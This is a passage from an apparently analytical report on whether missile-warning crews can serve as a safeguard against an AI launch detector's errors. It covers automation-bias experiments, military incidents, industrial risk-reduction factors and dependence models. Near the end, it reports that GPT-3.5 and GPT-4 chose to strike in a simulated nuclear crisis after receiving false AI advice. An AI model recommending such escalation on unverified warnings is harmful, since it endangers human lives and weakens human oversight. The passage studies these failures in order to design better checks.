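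The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and using formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking what a system can do. It leaves a fuller discussion of testers' role in safety engineering to future releases. It also recommends testing how people and machines work together, including whether operators trust the system as much as its reliability warrants. For a launch detector, such tests could show how often crews accept its errors, which an engineer would need to know before counting the crew as a safeguard.

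## How often do people accept a wrong warning?

The US military standard gives credit for a human check but sets no minimum for how well people must perform it. Researchers have measured how well people perform such checks since the 1990s, and the results vary widely. Nearly every airline pilot in one simulator study acted on a false fire message, while military cadets in a recent experiment followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias towards accepting automated advice seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. No single rate therefore applies to a missile-warning crew, but the experiments show some conditions that make people more likely to accept a wrong warning.

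### Pilots and a false engine fire

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, the cockpit's alert display showed a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today (2000), the pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators could reveal a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to establish a fire.

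Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. If an investigator asks a crew whether they confirmed a warning, the crew may therefore sincerely but wrongly say yes.

The result probably overstates how readily people would accept a false launch report. A real engine fire can spread quickly, and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, so a pilot may reasonably act first and check later. Nobody can treat a nuclear strike as a precaution in this way. The study also left open whether the automation had caused the errors, because it included no comparison with people who had no automated aid.

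### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a comparison of people working with and without an automated aid in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

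The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events on average, while students without it missed 3%. For six other events, the aid recommended an action that the map or gauges contradicted. The students followed 65% of these wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid alone was right on 88 events. The students corrected nearly six of its twelve errors but responded wrongly to about five of the events it had got right, so they added almost nothing to its accuracy. An engineer who counts only the errors a person catches will therefore overestimate the value of the human check.

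Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors, and those who thought it often gave wrong recommendations made fewer.

To check a warning in this experiment, the students only had to look at another part of the screen. But the joystick task demanded constant attention, and the students had little at stake. A missile-warning officer has a much stronger reason to check, and checking is the officer's main task. However, the officer may have no source as dependable as the gauges in the experiment.

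### Does a second person help?

The same researchers repeated the exercise with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the simulated aircraft while the other helped monitor it and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Across all the crews, students missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong recommendations. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as individuals to make each kind of error. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The study was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size. A companion simulator study also found the bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but had no lone pilots for comparison.

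An assessor should therefore not treat each extra officer at a warning centre as another independent check. Two officers who use the same screen see the same errors, and each may rely on the other to look for contrary evidence. The experiment doesn't rule out a better arrangement, such as giving one officer separate information and no other task.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Newer experiments support the conclusion about experts but also suggest that some groups resist wrong advice much better than others.

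### Military cadets who identified aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They could work out the answer from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to tell whether the advice was right.

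| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public are the most useful for judging how well a human check works, because they exclude rounds in which the advice was right. They also adjust for differences such as age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The paper's summary tables give higher figures, 14% and 23%, for how often people changed their answers. The paper does not explain the difference, but cadets changed their answers less often on both measures.

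The 8.3% probably understates how often wrong advice changed a correct judgment. Some cadets had already chosen the wrong answer that the AI then gave, so they had nothing to change. If 77% of their first answers were right, as in the practice rounds, wrong advice changed about 11% of the correct ones. The same calculation for the public gives about 35%. Both estimates are rough because the real rounds were harder than the practice rounds.

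The figures for rejecting right advice are hard to interpret, and the 44.4% is not evidence that cadets would reject nearly half of all true warnings. The paper describes the figures as responses to AI advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the table seems to include rounds in which the two agreed. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so about 520 easier rounds would have had advice of either kind. The table covers 516. If so, a cadet who was right, received AI agreement and kept the same answer would count as having rejected right advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

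Military education may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but the experiment cannot establish this. Cadets knew more about AI than the public and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They were also much better at the task, while the public's practice score was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The adjustment for practice scores may not fully account for that difference. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

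The public group came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) found that participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to a detector could therefore make users trust it more without making them better at judging its errors.

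### A simulated nuclear crisis

For an undergraduate thesis, a student gave 113 people a task much closer to nuclear decision-making. Participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. They learned the outcome after each of the first four crises.

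One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI model trained on military data. One of these two groups saw reasonable assessments in all four early crises, while the other saw one assessment among the four that was plainly much too high.

In the final crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike. Of the people who had previously seen only reliable advice, 31.4% chose to strike, compared with 8.8% of those who received no advice and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. The wrong recommendation seems to have raised the strike rate by more than 20 percentage points, and one earlier failure removed the effect.

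The percentages are 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. With such small groups, the strike rate after reliable advice could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to one in two. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and they knew nobody would die.

The experiment also had no group with human advice. If a confident human analyst had persuaded just as many people, the result would show a general tendency to follow advice. Other evidence makes this plausible. West Point cadets changed their answers at nearly the same rate after AI and human recommendations, but almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as human or AI advice.

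Having a person pass on the detector's report would therefore not solve the problem for a warning centre. It might make it worse if the next officer took that person's message as separate confirmation.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Many recent experiments with working professionals come from medicine. Their tasks resemble attack assessment in that a trained person has to judge uncertain evidence while seeing a machine's recommendation.

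*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of the bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
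|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. They did not necessarily accept the AI's error in all of these cases, because some may have made a different mistake. The table also compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

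Two pathology experiments found much lower rates. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), reviewers examined lung samples with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. These errors lowered a reviewer's accuracy in 12 cases, or about one for every ten errors. This count excludes cases in which the reviewer would have been wrong even without the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the rate of automation bias at about 7%.

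Differences in the tasks and measures probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of Dratsch and colleagues. A low average can also hide a large difference between easy and hard cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. It also cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI. An assessor therefore cannot assume that crews will fall back on their own judgment when the detector is wrong.

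### Patriot crews in Iraq

The experiments took place in safe conditions, but US Army crews faced a similar problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They operated Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Patriot had three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion. In two of them, the system had misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

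Patriot can fire without human input, or it can identify a target and leave the decision to the crew. Kahn and colleagues report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the incidents, the system was in the second mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target.

The Army had done much to encourage this response. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training emphasised routine drills over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also blamed the system's displays, software and operating procedures.

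These incidents show that trained military crews can approve a machine's error even when the result is fatal. They are not enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require knowing how many wrong identifications other Patriot crews rejected. They also show that an organisation can make a human check ineffective while keeping it in the procedure. If a warning centre's training rewards speed and agreement with the detector, its officers are likely to approve false reports, even when their job description calls for independent judgment.

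### When people reject a correct warning

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good automated advice and rely on their own judgment. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was military and descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had led them to expect an attack that weekend.

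Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected Aegis's output, while Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise it. Training the crew to rely more on Aegis might have helped if they distrusted it, but not if they misread the display under stress. In either case, they believed they were under attack when they were not, even though Aegis had the right information. Scepticism towards a detector can protect a crew against false warnings, but it can also lead a crew that already expects an attack to dismiss evidence that there isn't one.

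The pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, did not respond properly to a correct stall warning. Ice had caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot had shut off. So many other alerts appeared that the pilots had great difficulty recognising what was happening. Like the *Vincennes* crew, they may have failed to understand the information rather than decided to distrust it.

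Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people lost trust in a system after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Such distrust is a particular danger in missile warning, because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm a crew sees outside exercises will be false. Officers could reasonably come to expect that the next alarm will be false too.

The nuclear crisis experiment shows why researchers need to measure both how often people accept false warnings and how often they reject true ones. People who had seen the AI fail resisted its false warning in the final crisis, but that crisis included no true warning for comparison. They may have become better at judging the AI's advice, or they may have stopped listening to it.

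*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured both how often physicians distrusted correct AI outputs and how often they trusted wrong ones. Physicians assessed outputs from a model that used tools and showed its reasoning, and from a version without tools. They distrusted 52.9% of correct outputs from the version without tools, but only 4.6% from the version with tools. Their trust in wrong outputs hardly differed, at 27.4% without tools and 23.9% with them. The physicians were stating which outputs they would rely on, not treating patients, and the number of distrusted outputs was small. But the result suggests that a design change can greatly reduce distrust of correct outputs while leaving trust in wrong ones almost as common.

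### What carries over to warning crews

Warning crews have an advantage over the participants in these experiments because their main task is to judge whether a report is true, and they practise it. Horowitz and Kahn also note that people tend to become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. These are good reasons to expect warning crews to reject more false reports than the students did, and perhaps more than the airline pilots dealing with a possible fire.

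Other differences between the experiments and missile warning would make automation bias more likely in missile warning. Many of the experiments used advice that was wrong often enough for people to notice, while a detector good enough to use in missile warning might be wrong only a few times in an officer's career. In a 2016 review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The lung pathology trial is a partial counterexample. The AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time, but reviewers seldom reached a worse result by following its errors.

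Time pressure may affect the severity of errors more than their number. *Stuck on Suggestions* found no increase in the frequency of automation bias under time pressure, although there may have been too few cases to detect one. But wrong AI advice reduced participants' performance more when time was short. A warning crew under time pressure might likewise make a larger error when given a wrong description, for example by accepting a report of fifty missiles instead of one.

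The cadets are probably the closest to warning officers in background, but they were students judging pictures for a tiny amount of course credit. The nuclear crisis experiment is closer in subject, but most of its participants were amateurs. It also tested the decision to strike, which a national leader would make, while a warning officer only judges whether the report is true. People might accept a false report more readily when someone else will decide what to do about it.

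Evidence on missed warnings is thinner and older. The West Point experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem when the AI gives no alert, because participants always answered before any advice appeared. The student experiments did test this, and the lack of an alert had a large effect. Their 41% miss rate does not transfer directly to missile warning, because the students could see every event on their own instruments, while an officer may have no way to see a launch that the detector misses. If another sensor does show the launch, the student results are a reason to doubt that the officer will notice it.

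No group in these experiments caught at least 99 in 100 wrong recommendations, and most of the studies were too small to demonstrate a rate that high. Using these results to give a crew credit therefore also requires judging how much better warning officers would perform than the people studied.

### Which remedies have worked?

Experiencing a failure, as participants did in the nuclear crisis experiment, had the largest measured effect on whether people accepted false warnings. A warning centre could give its officers similar experience by including convincing detector errors in its exercises. The effect may fade, since participants saw the final false warning only minutes after the failure, while an officer might not see one for years after an exercise.

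Teaching people about the bias also helped in the student crew experiment, where students who learned about both kinds of error followed 43% of wrong recommendations, compared with 64% after ordinary training. They still missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a significant difference. This weakens a safety case that relies on a written instruction to check, because the students who received that instruction still followed 55% of the wrong recommendations.

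Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. This may be because careful people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a new rule that makes officers answer for their decisions would change little.

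People could also record their own view before they see the advice. The West Point experiment did this, which may be one reason its rates were low, but it had no group that saw the advice first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested AI as both a first and a second opinion in medical diagnosis. Both arrangements improved performance compared with conventional resources, so the trial gives no strong reason to think the order is decisive. In missile warning, the method would work only if officers had other evidence to judge before they saw the detector's report, and they have none when the report is the first sign of a launch.

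Explanations are a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that showing the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation helps an officer only if it points to something the officer can check. For example, if a detector highlights the bright spot in an infrared image that led to its report, the officer may find the report more convincing without learning whether the spot is a missile.

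Experience also seems to reduce the bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents with more radiology training were much less prone to it. The finding agrees with the mammogram experiment, but only 20 residents took part, and they read written cases instead of images.

Exercises that mix false reports with simulated attacks could train a crew as well as test it, if officers were told after each report whether it was false. Practice on false alarms alone might only teach them to reject every report.

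## How much risk reduction can an operator's response claim?

Engineers in the process industries usually assume that an operator responds correctly to an alarm nine times in ten, a risk reduction factor of 10, although experiments with pilots, cadets and doctors give widely different error rates. The engineers' figure describes how well people act on true alarms, but a missile-warning crew must also be able to reject false ones. Applying the same factor to the crew would mean assuming that they catch nine in ten false launch reports.

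### Ten for the operator

Plant engineers use the number in a layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that rate by each safeguard's chance of failing to stop it.

Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process industries' version of IEC 61508. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. The pressure can then rupture a column connected to the reactor and start a fire. The analysts assign a failure probability of 0.1 to each of four safeguards: the control system that shuts off the steam heating, the operator who responds to a low-flow alarm, the precautions against sparks, and the rules that keep people out of the area. They assign 0.01 to a relief valve. Multiplying the frequency of cooling loss by these five probabilities gives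 1e-7 per year, or once in ten million years. Without the operator, the result would be 1e-6 per year, or once in a million years.

The analysts justify the 0.1 they assign to the operator's response by noting that someone is always in the control room. They also check that the alarm and the steam control use different controllers, since one fault could otherwise disable both. If the steam control causes the accident, they give it no credit as a safeguard.

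Claiming a risk reduction factor of 10 for an operator's response to an alarm assumes that the operator will succeed nine times in ten, and a staffed control room is weak evidence of that. *Functional Safety: Finding the right balance* (Vaudrey and de Salis, 2017) cites a survey of 225 companies in which 43% used a factor of 10, about a quarter used 2 or less, and 3% used more than 10.

The British regulator HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (OG-47) allows a company to claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an alarm with a human response without a safety integrity level (SIL), though the alarm still needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one. Above 10, the alarm and the response together count as a safety instrumented system and come under IEC 61511. EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, uses the same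 threshold. Its definition includes the operator's action in the function that must reach SIL 1 or higher, so a company cannot meet the requirement just by buying a certified alarm unit.

OG-47 does not specify how reliable an operator is, but separate technical guidance from HSE gives two figures. In a well-designed system, engineers typically assume that the operator fails on one demand in ten. A failure rate of one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of all three.

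### Operator and equipment together

An alarm reduces risk only if the sensor, the electronics and the operator all work. The 2013 conference paper *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* gives example calculations in which the equipment alone fails on 4.5% of demands if the alarm runs through the ordinary control system, and on 2.4% if the equipment is SIL-rated. The table combines those rates with HSE's two figures for the operator, assuming that people and equipment fail independently.

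| How often the operator fails | Factor with ordinary control system | Factor with SIL-rated equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 30 |
| Never | 22 | 42 |

Once equipment failures are counted, a typical operator's response therefore reduces risk by less than a factor of 10. To reach 10 with the ordinary control system, the operator could fail no more than about once in 17 demands. Engineers who give the whole alarm layer a factor of 10, as in the reactor example, are assuming a better operator than HSE's typical one. Training can improve the factor only up to a limit, because operators cannot respond to an alarm that fails to sound.

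### What the operator needs

HSE draws on EEMUA's alarm guide for the conditions on alarms that are claimed to reduce risk by a factor of more than 10. The alarm should be independent of the process control system, unless that system is also safety-related. Each alarm needs a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and operators must train in it. The alarm must stand out from others, have the highest priority and stay on view while it is active. The company must also state and verify the operator workload and performance it claims.

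In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give a more specific test for the usual factor of 10. They accept it on expert judgment alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act, has explicit instructions, can respond without depending on other people, and gets feedback on whether the response is working. They also want the time allowed for the response to be at most half the time before the accident becomes unavoidable.

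A missile-warning crew would probably fail three parts of this test. The crew has minutes for the whole assessment, several people take part, and officers who dismiss a report may not learn whether they were right until missiles arrive or fail to arrive. The warning centre could still claim some credit, but it would have to support the claim with a more detailed prediction or with data from its own crews.

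Drills can supply such data, but supporting a high risk reduction factor takes many of them. If crews made no mistakes, 29 independent drills would show with 95% confidence that they fail less than one time in ten, and 299 would show that they fail less than one time in 100. Bridges and colleagues also refuse to credit an operator with correcting an accident that the same operator caused, because the fatigue or misunderstanding behind the error may persist. By the same reasoning, an analysis should give little credit for the chance that an officer who has already reported a launch as real will later change that judgment.

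Too many alarms can remove the credit even when the instructions are good. In the 1994 accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, an operator faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, according to Vaudrey and de Salis. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands) suggests that it may be wrong to claim any risk reduction when an operator receives more than 12 alarms an hour on average, or when nobody monitors the alarm system's performance. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* recommends a failure probability of at least 0.5 in unproven cases, which limits the risk reduction factor to 2.

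### How car makers count the driver

Car makers also give credit for a person's response, but they count it when they set the criticality level. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that engineers choose the level from three ratings: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others can avoid harm (controllability).

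A failure is in class C2, "normally controllable", if at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. The classes are about a factor of ten apart, which implies roughly 99% for C1, "simply controllable". C3 covers failures that are difficult or impossible to control.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the calculation as a sum of the three ratings, so one step of controllability changes the level by one step. A failure that could kill someone in a very common driving situation needs ASIL D at C3, ASIL C at C2 and ASIL B at C1. The credit for the driver's response is therefore about a factor of ten per step, similar to the plant operator's.

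The percentages look more exact than they are. According to Electronic Design, the standard doesn't specify which drivers the 90% refers to or how often "usually" is. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) identifies controllability as the critical factor in choosing the level, but finds it unclear how engineers should build the evidence for a rating.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the definition of controllability assumes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to a car that drives itself. Once the automation no longer needs the driver's constant attention, car makers generally raise the rating to C3, which removes the credit for the driver's response. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts that this will move some systems to higher ASILs. The same could happen to a launch detector if officers stopped examining the evidence themselves.

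### From acceptance rate to credit

False warnings get past the crew at a rate equal to the detector's false-warning rate multiplied by the chance that the crew accepts a false warning. The risk reduction factor is therefore one divided by that chance. If a detector produces one false warning a year and the crew accepts one in ten, a false warning gets past them about once in ten years, and the factor is 10. A false warning that gets past the crew does harm only if leaders then act on it, so any further checks would need their own estimates.

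One possible acceptance rate comes from the nuclear crisis experiment. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao reports that 31.4% of participants who had seen only reliable AI advice chose to strike when the AI gave a false warning. That gives a risk reduction factor of about 3.2 (1/0.314), but the group had only 35 people, so the true factor for people like them could plausibly be from 2 to 5. In ISO 26262's terms, only 69% avoided the harm, well short of the 90% needed for C2.

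This factor of about 3 is an illustration, not an estimate for warning crews, who have a different task and more training than the mostly amateur participants. Tao thinks the bias could be weaker or stronger in a real crisis. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets followed 8.3% of wrong recommendations, which would give a factor of 12.

In aviation, an assessor's choice of rate matters less than it might seem, because the probability limits differ by a factor of 100 from one severity class to the next. Neither a 3-fold nor a 12-fold risk reduction would justify lowering the criticality by one full level.

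### When the crew's errors follow the detector's

A crew can be much worse at catching the detector's errors than its record on independent tasks suggests. Suppose that officers who study raw sensor data without seeing the detector's report mistake a harmless event for a launch once in 100 cases. They may make this mistake far more often when the detector has just reported a launch, because the report affects how they read the same data.

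Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when one human error makes the next more likely. Their best-known formulas come from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis* (1983). The handbook sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between one task and the next.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five:

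Chance of error after an earlier error = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the chance of error when the tasks are independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is that the second error follows automatically from the first in a fraction a of cases, and the person has the usual chance k of error in the rest.

To apply this to missile warning, treat the detector's false report as the first error and the crew's acceptance of it as the second. For a crew with k = 0.01, the results are:

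| Dependence | Value of a | Chance that the crew accepts a false warning | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 17 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 7 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even low dependence removes most of the credit, and better officers cannot restore it because the factor can never exceed 1/a. A crew who never made an independent mistake would still have a factor of only 20 with low dependence and 2 with high dependence. Beyond a certain point, a warning centre gains more by giving its crew separate evidence than by improving their skill at reading the detector's screen.

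The formulas also show that a second officer may add little protection. If two officers each accept one in 100 false warnings and judge independently, both will accept one in 10,000. With high dependence, both will accept about one in 200. In the student experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, which is close to complete dependence.

These figures need caution for two reasons. THERP deals with successive human actions, so applying it to a machine and a crew is an analogy. Its values for the parameter *a* also had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

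Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence, using student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, they found values of *a* from about 0.2 to 1, all above THERP's moderate level. Each estimate rests on only 12 to 16 trials. In every pair listed, at least one student failed both actions, so the selection of pairs probably overstates dependence across the whole task. The results are too weak to replace the handbook's values, but they do not support treating zero dependence as normal.

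THERP analysts choose a dependence level by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. If an officer checks a launch report on the detector's own display moments after it appears, the check is closely related to the detection in all three respects, so high dependence would be a reasonable starting assumption. Analysts could justify a lower level if the officer read a separate radar before seeing the detector's report.

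A second AI system may not be a more independent check than a human operator. Tao gave the same crisis test to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After reliable advice, GPT-3.5 chose to strike in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten, while neither did so without advice. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones might do better. It still makes sense to follow Tao's recommendation to run separate AI systems in parallel, train them on different data, and keep each from seeing another's output.

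### Why most launch warnings would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good detector would produce mostly false warnings. The following example assumes one attack a century on average, a detector that reports 99% of attacks, and one false warning a year. None of these figures describes a real system.

Over 10,000 years at these rates, there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would report 99 of them and give 10,000 false warnings. About 1% of the 10,099 warnings would be true. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. A warning makes an attack far more likely than before, but the warning is still much more likely to be false than true.

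Suppose the crew also has a radar that confirms 90% of the real attacks the detector reports and, by coincidence, one in 1,000 of its false warnings. The radar would confirm about 89 real attacks and 10 false warnings, so about 90% of confirmed warnings would be true. A crew that accepted only confirmed warnings would have a risk reduction factor of 1,000 against false warnings.

That result depends almost entirely on the radar being independent, and an officer can't tell whether it is from two matching reports. If the radar had low dependence, as THERP defines it, it would confirm about 510 of the 10,000 false warnings instead of 10. Only 15% of confirmed warnings would then be true, and the factor would fall from 1,000 to about 20.

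A crew who strictly required confirmation would also dismiss about ten of the 99 attacks that the detector reports, because the radar fails to confirm them. A crew who dismissed every warning would reject all the false ones and be right 99% of the time, but would never report an attack.

The assumed attack rate matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If a severe crisis temporarily raised the attack rate to the equivalent of one a year, a warning from the detector would have about a 50% chance of being true before anyone looked at the radar. Officers therefore have good reason to consider the political situation, but if they overestimate the danger, they will find a false warning more convincing.

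### A missed warning gets no credit without other evidence

When the detector misses an attack and the crew has no independent information, the risk reduction factor is 1, however skilled or careful the officers are.

The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England showed the same weakness in a plant. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes how a faulty level sensor on a fuel tank prevented the high-level alarm from reaching the operator. A separate switch should have raised another alarm and shut off the flow, but it failed too. The tank overflowed, and the fire caused losses of about £1 billion. Vaudrey and de Salis add that operators had become used to letting the safety system stop the filling, so they were less likely to notice that it had failed to do so.

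Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that reviewers can also read an AI system's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, even when the system is silent only because it cannot detect the problem.

Independent information can earn some credit, but only to the extent that the crew notice it:

Chance that a missed warning stays missed = 1 − (chance that the other source shows the attack × chance that the crew notice)

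Suppose a radar shows 90% of the launches that the detector misses, and officers notice 59% of those. The 59% is the share of unannounced events that students with an automated aid caught on their own gauges. The crew would then catch 53% of the missed launches, reducing the risk by a factor of about 2. If the radar had its own alarm and officers always noticed it, the factor would be 10. Most of that improvement would come from the radar's alarm, because catching a launch would no longer depend on officers choosing to look.

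### Why the plant's factor does not transfer

The plant's factor of 10 is based on the chance that an operator fails to act on a true alarm, whereas the credit for a crew's response to a false launch warning depends on the chance that the crew accepts it. An assessor can't reliably infer one chance from the other. A crew that immediately acted on every warning would score perfectly on the plant's measure, but it would pass on every false warning and so earn a risk reduction factor of 1, or no reduction.

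The difference matters little in plants because a needless response, such as an unnecessary reactor shutdown, is usually safe. Bridges and colleagues value people's ability to recognise false alarms, and their model procedure includes a step for deciding whether the alarm is real. But they describe the benefit as avoiding an unnecessary shutdown, and their factor of 10 does not measure this benefit.

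Some of the conditions for crediting a plant operator's response could make a warning crew worse at rejecting false reports. Practising one simple response until it is automatic helps an operator close a valve in time, but it would discourage an officer from asking whether a launch report makes sense. A prominent alarm is probably also harder to doubt. The requirements for independence, enough time, a manageable workload and verified performance suit both tasks.

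False alarms also affect people differently from machines. An automatic shutdown system that trips too often is a nuisance, but it is still as likely to work when a real demand comes. Fialkowski and colleagues warn that as the share of false alarms rises towards 50%, operators lose confidence and their response falls towards zero. In the example above, 99% of launch warnings were false, but officers expect real attacks to be rare and practise for them.

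The plant figures apply more directly to the crew's other task, which is to recognise a true warning and pass it on. Even there, a risk reduction factor of 10 may be too high. The guidance with IEC 61511 gives a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, but 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. A crew who believed that a nuclear attack had begun would surely be under stress, so the factor would be between 1 and 2.

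## What do missile-warning crews check, and what does their record show?

US missile-warning crews check that two physically different kinds of sensor agree before they treat an attack as confirmed. The best-known American false alarms, in 1979 and 1980, came from computer faults, and crews rejected them within minutes because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. This is good evidence for giving crews separate sensor data, but there have been so few serious false warnings that it is weak evidence of how reliably a crew would reject the next one.

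### Two kinds of sensor

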